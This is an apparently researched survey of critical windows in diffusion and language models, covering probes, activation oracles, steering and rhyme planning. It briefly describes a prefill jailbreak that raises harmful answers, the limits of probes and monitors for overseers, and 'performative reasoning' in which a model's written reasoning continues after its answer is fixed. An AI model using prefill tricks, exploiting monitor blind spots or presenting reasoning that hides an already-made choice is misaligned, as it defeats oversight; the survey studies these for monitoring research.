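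Li and colleagues' clearest worked example is a masked diffusion language model that can write only two texts, which are equally likely and differ in $d$ positions. Each token is hidden independently with probability $t$. Any visible token in those $d$ positions identifies the text, so the choice is open only if all $d$ are hidden, which has probability $t^d$. The distance between the two partly hidden texts is $1-t^d$. In the forward-reverse experiment, the model fails to recover the original text with probability $t^d/2$, because it has to guess when all $d$ are hidden and guesses wrong half the time.

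The choice counts as open while $t^d$ is at least $1-\epsilon$ and as settled once it is at most $\epsilon^2$. The window therefore runs from $t=(\epsilon^2)^{1/d}$ to $t=(1-\epsilon)^{1/d}$. With $\epsilon=0.1$ this gives:

| Positions that differ | Still open at $t$ of about | Settled at $t$ of about | Share of tokens visible when settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 37% |
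| 100 | 0.999 | 0.955 | 4.5% |

Generation begins at $t=1$ with every token hidden and works down to $t=0$. If two possible texts differ in 100 places, the choice between them goes from open to settled while the visible share of tokens rises from 0.1 to 4.5 per cent. In a text of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly from the first visible token to the forty-fifth. The choice is settled this early because the number of differing tokens that must be visible hardly changes with the total, and texts that differ in more places reach that number sooner. By the time the choice is settled, an average of 4.5 of the 100 differing tokens are visible, compared with 3.7 of 10 when the texts differ in only 10 places.

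By the same reasoning, small differences can settle at almost any time. An honest payment order and a fraudulent one might differ only in the account number. If the account number were a single token, the window would cover nearly the whole run. In any one run, the choice would still happen in the single step when the token appeared, but nobody could predict which step. Broad features such as a text's topic or language are therefore good candidates for early settling, but details that matter a great deal to an overseer may not be.

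The method of corrupting the text also affects the width. *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models* (Chen and Wang, 2026) compares masking with two alternatives, replacing tokens at random and adding noise to a numerical version of the text. The analysis uses an artificial model that picks from a huge list of random binary strings of length $d$. The informative stretch takes up a share of the noise range on the order of $\log d/d$ with masking and $\sqrt{\log d/d}$ with the alternatives. For strings of 10,000 digits, ignoring constant factors, that is about 0.1 per cent with masking and 3 per cent with the alternatives.

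Finding a narrow window takes many calls to the network. With masking, a sampling program may need a number of calls roughly proportional to $d$, while about $\sqrt d$ are enough with the alternatives. Chen and Wang proved this for sampling from networks with small errors, not for monitoring, but someone who wants to inspect or steer a model inside its window also has to find the window first.

### Experiments on language models

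Li and colleagues first tested the theory on a case where they knew what result to expect. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, complete five sentences by choosing between two words, such as "Pirate" or "Ninja" in the first. They then cut off finished answers at various points and regenerated the rest, using 10,000 generations. The probability of regenerating the same answers jumped exactly where the first letters of each chosen word appeared. This confirms that the method finds choices in the right places, although readers could also find these choices in the text.

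Reasoning problems are a harder test because a solution can go wrong long before it reaches an answer. The experimenters used Llama and two models of similar size, Phi-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, logic and general knowledge. They took 400 questions from each benchmark, had the model write a step-by-step solution, and cut off growing fractions of it. At each cut, they had the model complete the solution 100 times and measured how often it reached its original answer. They defined a critical window as a jump of more than 0.5 in that probability between neighbouring cuts.

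On the mathematics benchmark MATH, windows appeared in 42.2 per cent of Llama's solutions, 30.2 per cent of Phi's and 16.6 per cent of Qwen's. Sudden settling was common by this definition, but most solutions didn't show it. In some, the answer may have been nearly certain from the start, and in others its probability may have risen gradually.

For example, one problem given to Qwen was to count the quadrilaterals that can be formed from the five corners of a regular pentagon and its centre. The window fell on a passage that wrongly required the centre to be one of the four points. Qwen then calculated 10, but the right answer was 15.

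Solutions with windows were less accurate than those without for every model and benchmark. The gap ranged from 3 percentage points for Qwen on AQuA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, to 73 points for Llama on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions. This gap doesn't show that windows cause errors, because windows can appear only on questions where the model's answers vary, and those are often harder for the model. On an easy question, a model gives the same answer on nearly every run, even from a blank start, so the probability of that answer starts too high to jump by half.

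The threshold of 0.5 is also a convention, and the spacing of the cuts limits how precisely anyone can locate a jump. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) uses a more formal method, Bayesian change-point models, to test whether a series contains abrupt changes and estimate where they occur. Measuring when text models settle raises other questions, including what counts as the same answer.

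Li and colleagues also interrupted Llama and asked for its answer immediately. These answers matched the final one less often than the answers Llama reached when allowed to finish, especially in mathematics. A solution can therefore be nearly certain to reach an answer that the model can't yet give when asked.

### Limits on what any probe could read

The theory implies that when a chatbot samples its tokens, no probe, however good, can predict the outcome better than the text so far allows. The chatbot's activations at any point depend only on that text and contain no information about random draws still to come. In the example of the two masked texts, even a perfect probe would be right at most 55 per cent of the time when the window opens. By the time the window closes, a perfect probe would be right at least 99.5 per cent of the time. A real probe may be much less accurate at either point.

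The theorem uses only the probabilities of outputs and how the experimenter erases those outputs, so it doesn't help locate a choice inside the network. Two networks with entirely different layers would have identical windows if their probabilities matched for every text. Finding the layer or component involved requires separate experiments on activations.

Explaining the window also doesn't guarantee a good monitor. Li and colleagues reproduced a known jailbreak in which the attacker writes the opening words of a compliant reply, and found that a few words sharply raised the rate of harmful answers. Their theory suggests detecting these attacks by comparing how probable a text is under the normal model and under a version with its refusals removed. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, this comparison caught at most 10 per cent of the attacks in any of seven categories, while a classifier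 trained on activations caught between 66 and 100 per cent. The altered model only approximated the normal model's unsafe behaviour, which may explain part of the difference.

### Windows that are long, missing or hard to define

Li and colleagues call a window small if its length shrinks, or at least doesn't grow, as outputs get longer. A small window in this sense can still be very long. One of their examples models solving a maths problem as a random walk, in which a strong solver steps towards the solution with probability $0.5+\Delta$ and a weak one with probability $0.5-\Delta$. The window is the period in which it becomes clear which solver is at work. It lasts on the order of $1/\Delta^2$ steps, which is tens of thousands if $\Delta$ is 0.004.

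The paper also acknowledges that the stretch between $T_{\text{end}}$ and $T_{\text{start}}$ may not exist, in which case the theorem gives no information. This happens when the members of a group differ more from one another than from outsiders. Unsafe answers could well be such a group, since instructions for making a poison resemble a cooking recipe more than they resemble a fraudulent email. A model might then never settle on giving an unsafe answer before settling on which one to give.

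Rare behaviour weakens the guarantee further. If the target group makes up one output in 10,000, then $W$ is 9,999, and with $\epsilon=0.1$ the bound is about 700. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so this bound guarantees nothing. The window may still exist, because one telling token identifies a rare text as surely as a common one, but proving that with the theorem would require a far smaller $\epsilon$.

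Features that vary continuously don't fit the theory either. Li and Chen point out that it should take less noising to turn an orange car red or yellow than to turn it purple, so no single boundary separates one colour from the rest. But they measured fairly sharp changes in some features of Stable Diffusion's pictures, such as the background.

Physicists call the same transition speciation. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, describes the windows as phase transitions that become sharp when the data have many dimensions. At high noise, the mathematical landscape that guides generation has a single valley. At a critical moment, the valley splits in two, and each run ends up in one or the other.

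Even in this idealised setting, the timing depends on the definition. *Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) distinguishes when a run becomes committed to a class from when the landscape changes shape. The change of shape can also be timed at two different points, because new valleys may appear before the old one disappears. Step numbers aren't directly comparable between samplers, since each may remove noise at its own pace. For models of discrete data such as text, *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a criterion for speciation that doesn't depend on that pace.

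### Models that draw no new random numbers

The theory assumes that the model makes random choices as it regenerates, but some sampling routines make none after the start. At a temperature of zero, a language model always takes the most probable token. Li and colleagues note that it then has only one way to continue, so critical windows can't exist. Image generators that draw random numbers only at the start have a similar problem. For a prompt $c$ and a random seed $s$ that fixes the starting noise, the picture is a fixed function of the two:

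$$x=F(c,s).$$

In principle, a probe could then predict the output with 100 per cent accuracy at any point in generation, which helps to explain how Tinaz and colleagues could predict layout early. The starting noise had already determined where the apple would go if nobody intervened.

The forward-reverse experiment still works with these image generators, because the experimenter adds different noise each time. Other researchers save the half-finished picture and rerun generation from there, which requires a random sampler. Li and Chen expect features to appear to settle later in the forward-reverse experiment, because the added noise can disturb a feature that the saved picture would have kept. For text, the two tests are the same, because deleting the end of a text leaves exactly the half-finished version.

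Alternatively, the experimenter can intervene. With a language model at zero temperature, they can replace a word halfway through a solution, let the model finish, and see whether the answer changes. The result depends on the size of the edit, since a large enough edit will alter almost any answer.

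## When do image generators settle what a picture will show?

Image generators appear to fix a picture's layout first, its style later and its fine texture last. The evidence for this order comes partly from reading activations during generation and partly from changing them. Neither method alone reliably shows when a feature is settled, because a feature may be settled before anyone can read it from the activations, and an edit can fail by coming too early as well as too late.

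### Predicting the layout in the first step

Tinaz and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on activations from Stable Diffusion v1.4, using 200,000 prompts. They trained separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last of the model's 50 steps and for three places in the network. One of these places is the bottleneck, where the U-Net compresses the picture into an 8 by 8 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position. The autoencoder describes each position with 10 or 20 of its 5,120 features. At the bottleneck, 20 features reproduced about 60 per cent of the variation in the activations, so the features miss much of what the network computes there.

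The researchers labeled the features by matching where each was active to the objects in pictures from another 40,000 prompts, and they call the resulting list a concept dictionary. To predict where an apple will be, they look up the strongest features at each position and convert those features' labels into word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words of similar meaning. They then mark the positions whose vectors are close to the vector for "apple".

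They scored the predictions by intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},$$

where $A$ is the predicted area and $B$ is the area the object covers in the finished picture. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the areas don't overlap. On 5,000 new prompts, activations from the bottleneck in the first step scored about 0.26. If the two areas are equally large, each then covers about 41 per cent of the other, which gives a rough idea of where the apple will be but not of its outline. Scores levelled off by the middle of generation, partly because the software's outlines were by then often less accurate than the predictions.

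The scoring left out objects that the software could not find in the finished picture, so it measures how well activations predict where an object will be, not whether it will appear. Tinaz and colleagues also give no score for a guess that ignores the activations. Such a guess would get some overlap by placing the subject near the centre and the sky at the top, where they tend to be, so it is hard to say how much of the 0.26 comes from the activations.

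The missing comparison also makes one of their more striking results harder to interpret. The generator uses classifier-free guidance, which means it estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. In the first step, the pass without the prompt receives only the starting noise, yet its activations also predicted the layout, though less accurately. The noise may already make some positions for the apple more likely, which would fit a sampler that draws random numbers only at the start. But the predictions may also partly reflect where apples usually appear.

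### Moving objects and changing styles

To find out what could still change, Tinaz and colleagues edited activations at the bottleneck during three stages of denoising: the first 40 per cent, the next 40 per cent and the last 20 per cent. In the layout test, they tried to confine each of ten common objects to each quarter of the picture in turn. The paper's example pictures show only three of these objects (a bee, a book and a dog). In the style test, they used 1,000 prompts and added a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings at every position.

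| Stage of the edit | Object in the chosen quarter | Style edit counted as a success | Average rise in similarity to the style | Overall change to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object placed at random would land in the chosen quarter 25 per cent of the time. By that standard, layout edits worked well in the early stage and had no effect at the end. The researchers consider the middle-stage result comparable to chance too.

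The success rates for style can mislead, because an edit counted as a success if it raised the picture's similarity to the target style by any amount, as measured by a model that compares pictures with words. Final-stage edits succeeded 78 per cent of the time by this test, although they changed only minor texture. (This figure follows the paper's table; its text swaps the early and final rates.) The size of the increase is a better guide, and it was about three times as large in the middle stage as in the other two.

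Early style edits changed the pictures most, but they rearranged the scene without making it look like a cartoon or a painting. The same kind of edit worked later, so the style had not already settled when the early edits failed. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that a consistent style emerges only in the middle stage. The early features they used may also have been poorly suited to changing style. They chose these features by matching their labels to those of the middle-stage features, but the labels attached to a single feature were less alike in the first step than later.

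The failure of layout edits in the middle stage also has more than one possible explanation. A U-Net narrows the picture to the bottleneck and then widens it again, and skip connections carry activations directly from the narrowing half to the widening half. An edit at the bottleneck does not change those activations, and information can also bypass the edit through the pass without the prompt. Tinaz and colleagues think this leakage explains why their early edits had to be so strong. They used a strength of 4,000 on their scale in the early stage, 400 in the middle and 1,000 at the end, and they report only one strength per stage for layout. A stronger edit in the middle might have moved the objects, or it might just have ruined the picture, since the weaker one already caused visible distortions.

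One of the middle-stage failures suggests that "layout" covers several features. The researchers tried to move a large book to the top left of a picture, where there was a tea cup. The book stayed where it was, but the cup turned into a second book. The arrangement of shapes seems to have been settled by then, while the identity of at least one object could still change.

The last column of the table shows how much a picture changed but not whether the change was wanted. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, compare wanted with unwanted change by dividing the average change in the target attribute by the average change in unrelated attributes, both measured by classifier scores. Their edits scored about 4.5 for adding a smile but only 1.1 for enlarging a nose, so the nose changed hardly more than a typical unrelated attribute. Both scores were the best among the methods they compared.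 They trained only on activations from the noisier half of generation, so their results don't show how an edit's side effects depend on its timing.

### Asking questions about an unfinished picture

A concept dictionary can be used to locate objects, but not to tell whether a man will have a beard or what time of day the picture will show. Yamamoto and colleagues trained activation oracles to answer such questions about Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. A small network compresses the activations of 1,024 picture patches into 64 placeholder tokens, which go into the language model Llama-3.1-8B together with a question. They trained separate oracles for steps 6, 13 and 21 of 28, using about 2.5 million questions and answers on 500,000 pictures. Each oracle took around nine days to train on a single processor.

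Half of the test questions were about details that the prompt specified, and half were about details that it left open, such as the colour of a letter. The researchers discarded questions whose answers another model could guess from the wording. They then put 3,000 questions of each kind to the oracles about 1,000 new pictures. At step 6, the shares of correct answers were:

| What the model received | Details in the prompt | Details left open |
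|---|---|---|
| Oracle with no activations | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Oracle with activations from another picture | 22.2% | 37.5% |
| Image-reading model with the decoded preview | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Oracle with the right activations | 55.3% | 66.6% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, a language model, judged these answers. Its verdicts matched those of the researchers' main judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, on more than 90 per cent of the oracle's answers, but nobody checked either judge against human ratings.

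The oracle did much worse when given the wrong activations, so it was clearly extracting information specific to each picture. It is less certain that the preview lacked this information. The oracle had been trained on millions of questions about this generator, while the image-reading model was a general-purpose one that had not been trained on half-denoised pictures. An image-reading model trained equally well on previews might close part of the gap.

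There is little reason to read activations for details stated in the prompt, because a language model given only the prompt answered between 80 and 90 per cent of the questions about them. For details the prompt left open, the oracle beat both that model and an image-reading model given the prompt and the preview.

As generation went on, the oracles' accuracy on details in the prompt stayed about the same, while their accuracy on open details rose. Yamamoto and colleagues sorted the questions on open details into 12 categories and compared how much accuracy rose in each between steps 6 and 21. It rose least for lighting, viewpoint, and the presence and placement of objects, and they take this as a sign that these features form early. It rose most for textures, clothing and hair, colours, and the exact identity of objects, such as the species of an animal. Colours and materials became much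 more readable between steps 6 and 13, and the number of objects between steps 13 and 21.

This broadly matches the order that Tinaz and colleagues found, with coarse features coming before fine ones. But "layout, then style, then texture" is probably too simple, because lighting affects the look of the whole picture, as style does, yet was readable about as early as layout.

The step numbers of the two studies are not directly comparable. In Stable Diffusion 3.5's schedule, the weight of the noise is still about 0.91 at step 6, 0.77 at step 13 and 0.47 at step 21. Yamamoto and colleagues trained no oracle for any step before 6 and compare the categories only from that step onwards, so their comparison neither confirms nor contradicts the claim that layout is readable in the first step.

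### When the oracle gets it wrong

The oracle might fail to predict at step 6 how many balloons a picture will contain even if the number is already settled. Its first network shrinks a grid of 32 by 32 patches to 8 by 8, which could easily blur several small balloons into one.

Yamamoto and colleagues provide direct evidence that the details found in activations depend on which oracle reads them. They tested each oracle on activations from steps it had not trained on, and accuracy generally fell as the steps grew further apart. An oracle trained at step 21 therefore does worse on activations from step 6 than one trained at step 6, although the activations are identical. Researchers who had only the step-21 oracle might conclude that many details form later than they do. Similarly, a better oracle than any they trained might read the number of balloons at step 6 or earlier. If the sampler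 draws no random numbers after the start, the starting noise and the prompt fix the number of balloons before the first step, whether or not any oracle can read it.

A correct answer does not prove that a feature is settled either, because early edits could still change a layout that was already partly readable. To find out when the number of balloons settles, someone would have to rerun the same picture from step 6 with fresh noise, which neither study did.

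### Steering through the oracle's answers

An oracle might answer correctly by relying on accidental patterns in the activations that have no influence on the picture. Yamamoto and colleagues tested this by using the oracle to train the generator. They added a LoRA, a small set of extra weights, and adjusted it until the oracle preferred a desired answer $a^+$, such as "Pencil", to an undesired one $a^-$, such as "Photography". If $\ell(a)$ is the average log-probability per token that the oracle assigns to answer $a$, the training minimises

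$$\log\left(1+e^{-(\ell(a^+)-\ell(a^-))}\right)$$

averaged over three questions. A second term penalises changes in the oracle's answers to general questions, such as what the main subject is. Had the oracle relied on accidental patterns, this training would have changed its answers but not the pictures in the intended way.

The pictures did change when the researchers trained weights for eight attributes. These were watercolour, ink drawing, anime, pencil sketch, sepia, minimal composition, golden-hour light and rain. The researchers compared the results with two other methods. One trained the weights the same way but replaced the oracle with a model that reads the preview. The other, Concept Sliders, is an existing method that trains weights from a pair of phrases such as "as a pencil sketch" and "as a photograph". Strong edits succeed more often but also change more of the picture, so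 the comparison limits how different the edited pictures may look on average, measured by a score called DreamSim.

| Method | Success at limit 0.3 | Success at limit 0.4 | Success at limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview reader | 0.164 | 0.273 | 0.312 |
| Concept Sliders | 0.168 | 0.566 | 0.758 |
| Activation oracle | 0.406 | 0.676 | 0.812 |

The oracle's lead was largest at the tightest limit, although it still failed on most pictures there. For minimal composition, however, Concept Sliders did better at that limit, succeeding in 44 per cent of cases compared with 31 per cent for the oracle.

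The test may exaggerate the oracle's lead over Concept Sliders. The researchers tried six strengths for the oracle but only four for Concept Sliders, each double the one before. For watercolour, Concept Sliders' success rate rose from 19 per cent at the tightest limit to 100 per cent at the next. A strength between the ones they tried might well have done better within the tightest limit. The researchers also chose every method's strengths using the same 32 prompts per attribute on which they measured success, which tends to inflate the results.

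The experiment provides good evidence that the oracle reads activations that shape the picture, but no evidence about when the style settles. Although the oracle read activations at step 6, the new weights acted at all 28 steps, so the style could have changed at any of them.

### Which parts of the network matter

Yamamoto and colleagues also used the oracle to find which parts of the generator are responsible for a given attribute. Using pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", they estimated how much each of 1,375 components shifted the oracle from one answer towards the other. This technique, attribution patching, uses gradients to approximate the effect of swapping a component's output without running the generator separately for each component.

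They checked the estimates with real swaps. Replacing the outputs of the four highest-scoring components changed the attribute in 56 per cent of cases, and replacing those of the top 32 changed it in 86 per cent. The figures were 32.5 and 60 per cent for components chosen with the preview reader, and 7.5 and 12.5 per cent for randomly chosen components. These averages cover five attributes, with only 16 pairs of pictures for each.

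Some components mattered for every attribute, especially one in the first block that processes each position separately. Others were more specialised, such as those in block 14, which had the largest share of the total score for door colour at all three steps. When the researchers trained new weights on only the top eight components for an attribute, they succeeded in 34 per cent of pictures on average, compared with 17 per cent for the top eight of a different attribute and 8 per cent for random ones. Making a dry subject wet worked in only 12 per cent of pictures, even with the top components for that attribute.

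The scores also changed during generation. The share that attention heads contributed by reading the prompt fell at later steps, which suggests that the generator relies less on the prompt and more on the existing picture as the noise clears. This would help explain why layout is hard to change late in generation. But the real swaps lasted for all 28 steps, so they confirm which components matter but not when they matter.

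### Do the stages hold in diffusion transformers?

Newer image generators have mostly replaced the U-Net with a transformer. Tinaz and colleagues expect the same stages to appear there because they attribute them to the denoising task rather than the architecture, but they did not test this. The results from the oracle come from Stable Diffusion 3.5, which is a diffusion transformer, and they support half of the prediction, that coarse features become readable before fine ones. Yamamoto and colleagues also describe a parallel study by Dahary and colleagues, who read the activations at the positions of the prompt's words instead of the picture's patches. They too found substantial information about the finished picture at early steps, in pictures of a single person.

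Each of Tinaz and colleagues' sparse autoencoders covers one moment, so following a feature from one step to the next requires matching dictionaries afterwards. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained sparse autoencoders that work at every step of the diffusion transformer PixArt-α. They rescale and shift each activation by amounts that depend on the step, because the same activation can mean different things at different noise levels. The features changed abruptly at the step when contours appeared in the picture, which Huang and colleagues take as support for the idea that the model generates coarse structure before fine detail. They also edited the features to remove Rococo ornament from a house and to make a boy look older, but they did not compare the same edit at different stages.

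Yeung and colleagues trained one autoencoder on whole runs, after subtracting the part of each step's activations that could be predicted linearly from the previous sampled step. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a U-Net, that prediction accounted for about two thirds of the variation in later activations. The activations fell into an early phase of 10 to 15 steps out of 50 and a longer phase in which they differed mainly in scale. The short early phase is consistent with the layout forming first, but the researchers did not test which features of the picture formed during it.

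They tested whether their features reveal when something new enters the image. They switched the prompt partway through generation, for instance from a cat to a tiger, at one of four known times. The five features that changed most identified the right time in 60 per cent of 1,160 cases. An autoencoder trained on whole runs without the subtraction was right in 25 per cent, the same as guessing.

Yeung and colleagues then repeated the idea on DiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer that generates pictures from class labels instead of prompts, and switched the label at one of three times. A classifier given five features identified the right time in 62 per cent of cases, compared with 54 per cent for an autoencoder in the style of Huang and colleagues and 33 per cent for guessing. This confirms that researchers can tell when a change occurred inside a transformer, but only for a change they introduced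 themselves. Yeung and colleagues leave open whether their features play a causal role, and a late switch could register in the activations without altering much of the picture.

None of these studies repeated the layout and style edits stage by stage in a transformer. Such a test would be especially useful because a transformer would avoid the leakage through the U-Net's skip connections, as Tinaz and colleagues point out. If layout edits still failed from the middle stage onwards, at several strengths, it would be much harder to blame the failure on the tool.

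## When do language models settle what they will say?

Unlike an image generator, a language model that writes one token at a time never produces a rough version of its whole answer. It may still favour one answer long before writing it. Researchers have looked for this mainly in yes-or-no questions, rhymes and multiple-choice exams, where they know in advance which words to check.

### Measuring a preference before the answer appears

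Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked the small model Qwen3-4B-Instruct whether the sum of four numbers was even. The model had to fill in five lines: two partial sums, the total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict of "yes" or "no". After every token, the researchers computed how likely the model was to write each verdict if it had to give one immediately. They then took the log-odds,

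$$\delta_t=\log P(\text{yes}\mid\text{text so far})-\log P(\text{no}\mid\text{text so far}).$$

If we count only these two verdicts, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-\delta_t})$. Log-odds of 0, 2 and −2 therefore correspond to probabilities of 50, 88 and 12 per cent for "yes".

Suppose the numbers are 14, 9, 3 and 5. They add up to 31, so the verdict should be "no". With invented log-odds, a run might look like this:

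| Token | What the model has just written | Log-odds | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 1.2 | 77% |
| 10 | First partial sum, 23 | 2.6 | 93% |
| 20 | Second partial sum, 8 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 27 | Start of the line for the total | 0.5 | 62% |
| 33 | Total, 31 | −3.1 | 4% |
| 38 | "odd" | −9.0 | 0.01% |
| 43 | Verdict, "no" | | |

The answer onset is the first token at which a simple program can extract the verdict from the text, here token 43. The commitment time is the earliest token at which the log-odds favour the eventual verdict by at least 2 and don't change sign between then and the onset. Here that is token 33, so the lead is 10 tokens. Token 10 doesn't count because the log-odds there strongly favoured the other verdict.

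The commitment time can only be found afterwards, because nobody watching the run at token 33 could know that the preference would last. It also differs from the point at which resampling always gives the same answer. Resampling would be uninformative here because Zhang and colleagues had the model choose the most probable token every time. The log-odds avoid this problem, but they measure which verdict the model would favour now, not how likely it is to give that verdict in the end.

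### How large the lead is

The researchers ran 352 questions in four versions. Three versions asked whether a sum was even, and the fourth asked whether one pair of numbers had a larger sum than another. They later repeated the experiment with stricter control of the output format.

| Question | Mean lead in tokens | Median lead | Mean lead in the stricter rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sum even? | 17.4 | 10 | 3.5 |
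| The same, reworded | 19.7 | 10 | 4.7 |
| The same, answered "affirmative" or "negative" | 17.2 | 9 | 4.2 |
| Is the first pair larger? | 31.1 | 36 (correct answers only) | 13.7 |

The template may explain much of the lead on the even-or-odd questions. Once the model has written the total, a reader can see whether it is even, and by a rough count the verdict follows about ten tokens later, which matches the median lead. The lead of about four tokens in the rerun is close to the distance between the word "even" or "odd" and the verdict. In many runs, the model's preference may have become stable only when the text already showed the answer.

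The comparison questions are better evidence of early commitment. The verdict came after about 37 tokens on average and the median lead was 36, so the model typically favoured its eventual answer from almost the first token. The measure tracks what the model will say, whether or not it is true. The model got 10 of these 64 questions wrong, and in eight of the ten it had committed to the wrong verdict an average of 19 tokens before giving it.

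Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that a monitor could apply during a run. The monitor would stop as soon as the log-odds passed 2 and had kept the same sign for three tokens. The preference at that point matched the final answer 95 per cent of the time on the comparison questions, but only 51 or 52 per cent of the time on the even-or-odd questions, because the model began with strong preferences that later flipped. In the stricter rerun, rules tuned on earlier runs of the same template were right in 90 to 100 per cent of new runs, with mean leads of 6 to 18 tokens. These rules also required the monitor to wait until a set fraction of the way through the response, which is easy to judge in a five-line template but not in free text.

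A linear probe could recover the log-odds from the activations at one layer, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.96 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same version of the even-or-odd question. The correlation fell to 0.44 on the reworded version when they trained the probe only on the other two. Training on all three together brought it back to 0.95, so the activations did contain the information, but in a different direction from the one the probe had learned. This makes such a probe harder for an overseer to rely on, because the overseer can't choose how users word their requests.

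Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little effect. At the strongest setting, the log-odds moved the intended way in 68 per cent of cases, but the average shift was only 0.12, and flipping the preference would typically have required a shift of about 2.6. In a small test, none of the final answers changed.

### Planned rhymes

Rhyming is a different sort of test, because the model has to reach a particular sound several words later while keeping the line sensible. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku finished a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers replaced part of the network with a more readable approximation built from 30 million learned features. Features for "rabbit"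 and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line.

The researchers then changed those features in the original model. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model tended to write a different line that ended on "habit". When they added a feature for "green" from another poem, the model was likely to end on that word. The edits worked only at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line on the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, even when this broke the rhyme.

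This is good causal evidence that the features at the line break help determine both the last word and the words leading up to it. It is weaker evidence that the model has committed to one ending, since two candidates were active at once. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their examples are selected successes and that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

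Outsiders cannot reproduce results from a closed model, so for *What's the Plan?* Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They built a steering vector from first lines with two different rhymes and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. Gemma 2 9B then ended a couplet on "light" instead of "sing", again with different words earlier in the line. In another test, they gave each model only the second line it had written, without the last word. The models still supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance, which suggests that the rest of the line had been leading up to it. Maar and colleagues conclude that this kind of planning is universal.

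In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. When they replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B followed the new rhyme in up to 63 per cent of runs, but Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. Five of Gemma's attention heads, which copy information from the rhyme word to the line break, accounted for most of the effect. The other two models relied on the first line's last word throughout and didn't use the rhyme information at the line break, even though it was readable there.

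The two findings are compatible. Maar and colleagues picked the position that worked best for each model, and this could be the last word of the first line. An edit there may make the model behave as if the line had ended in a different word, which requires no plan at the line break. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* likewise reports that Qwen-3 models often identify a rhyme early but seldom plan far ahead, even at 14 billion parameters.

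Rhymes are also unusual in being predictable. The rhyming word came an average of eight tokens after the line break. When Ma and Rui trained probes on ordinary text, the probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than guessing common tokens would.

### A wrong answer about a car wash

Someone who wants to wash their car at a car wash 100 metres away has to drive, because the car needs to be there. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B 210 times whether to walk or drive in this situation. The model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times, and gave no clear recommendation the other six times.

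Extended reasoning hardly helped. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the model still recommended walking in 85 to 100 per cent of sampled responses, depending on its instructions. Extended reasoning had seemed to help in Jo's first run, but that run's limit of 1,024 tokens had cut off 31 responses before they reached an answer.

Jo then asked an activation oracle, just before the model wrote its recommendation, whether the model was going to say "walk" or "drive". The oracle's answer was "walk" for 10 of 16 responses that went on to recommend walking and for five of six that went on to recommend driving, but for only 4 of 23 unrelated texts. Jo takes this as preliminary evidence that walking is the model's default and that longer reasoning occasionally overrides it late. If so, the oracle detected the default in those five driving responses before the model had settled on its recommendation.

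Another possible explanation is that the oracle gave its own answer instead of reading the other model's. The oracle is a modified version of Qwen3-8B, which nearly always answers this question with "walk". If the activations revealed that the conversation was about walking or driving to a car wash, the oracle may have answered the question itself. That would explain why it said "walk" even before recommendations to drive. Jo checked that the oracle was not merely repeating nearby words, and it still said "walk" for five of the eight fragments that contained "drive" or "driving" but not "walk". This doesn't rule out the possibility that the oracle was giving its own answer.

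The result also depended heavily on how Jo worded the question to the oracle. As a check, Jo gave the oracle activations from the recommendation itself, where the answer should be easy to find. The oracle identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases when the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 when Jo asked what answer the model was going to give. The study tested one model on one question, at one layer, and the apparent strengthening of the signal during the response could be chance.

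### Reasoning after the answer is predictable

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two multiple-choice exams: MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which consists of graduate-level science problems. At each point in the written reasoning, they tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways. They trained a probe on the model's activations, interrupted the model and made it answer at once, and had another language model read the text and report whether the text had indicated an answer yet.

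Probes that read a single token did little better than chance. The probes that worked combined activations from all the tokens so far, giving more weight to informative tokens.

On MMLU, the probe and the interrupted model were highly accurate from the start of the reasoning, well before the text indicated a choice. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, because the model keeps writing as if the answer were still open. Asked what people meant by the term "New World Order", DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe had predicted the final choice with more than 90 per cent confidence since before the first word.

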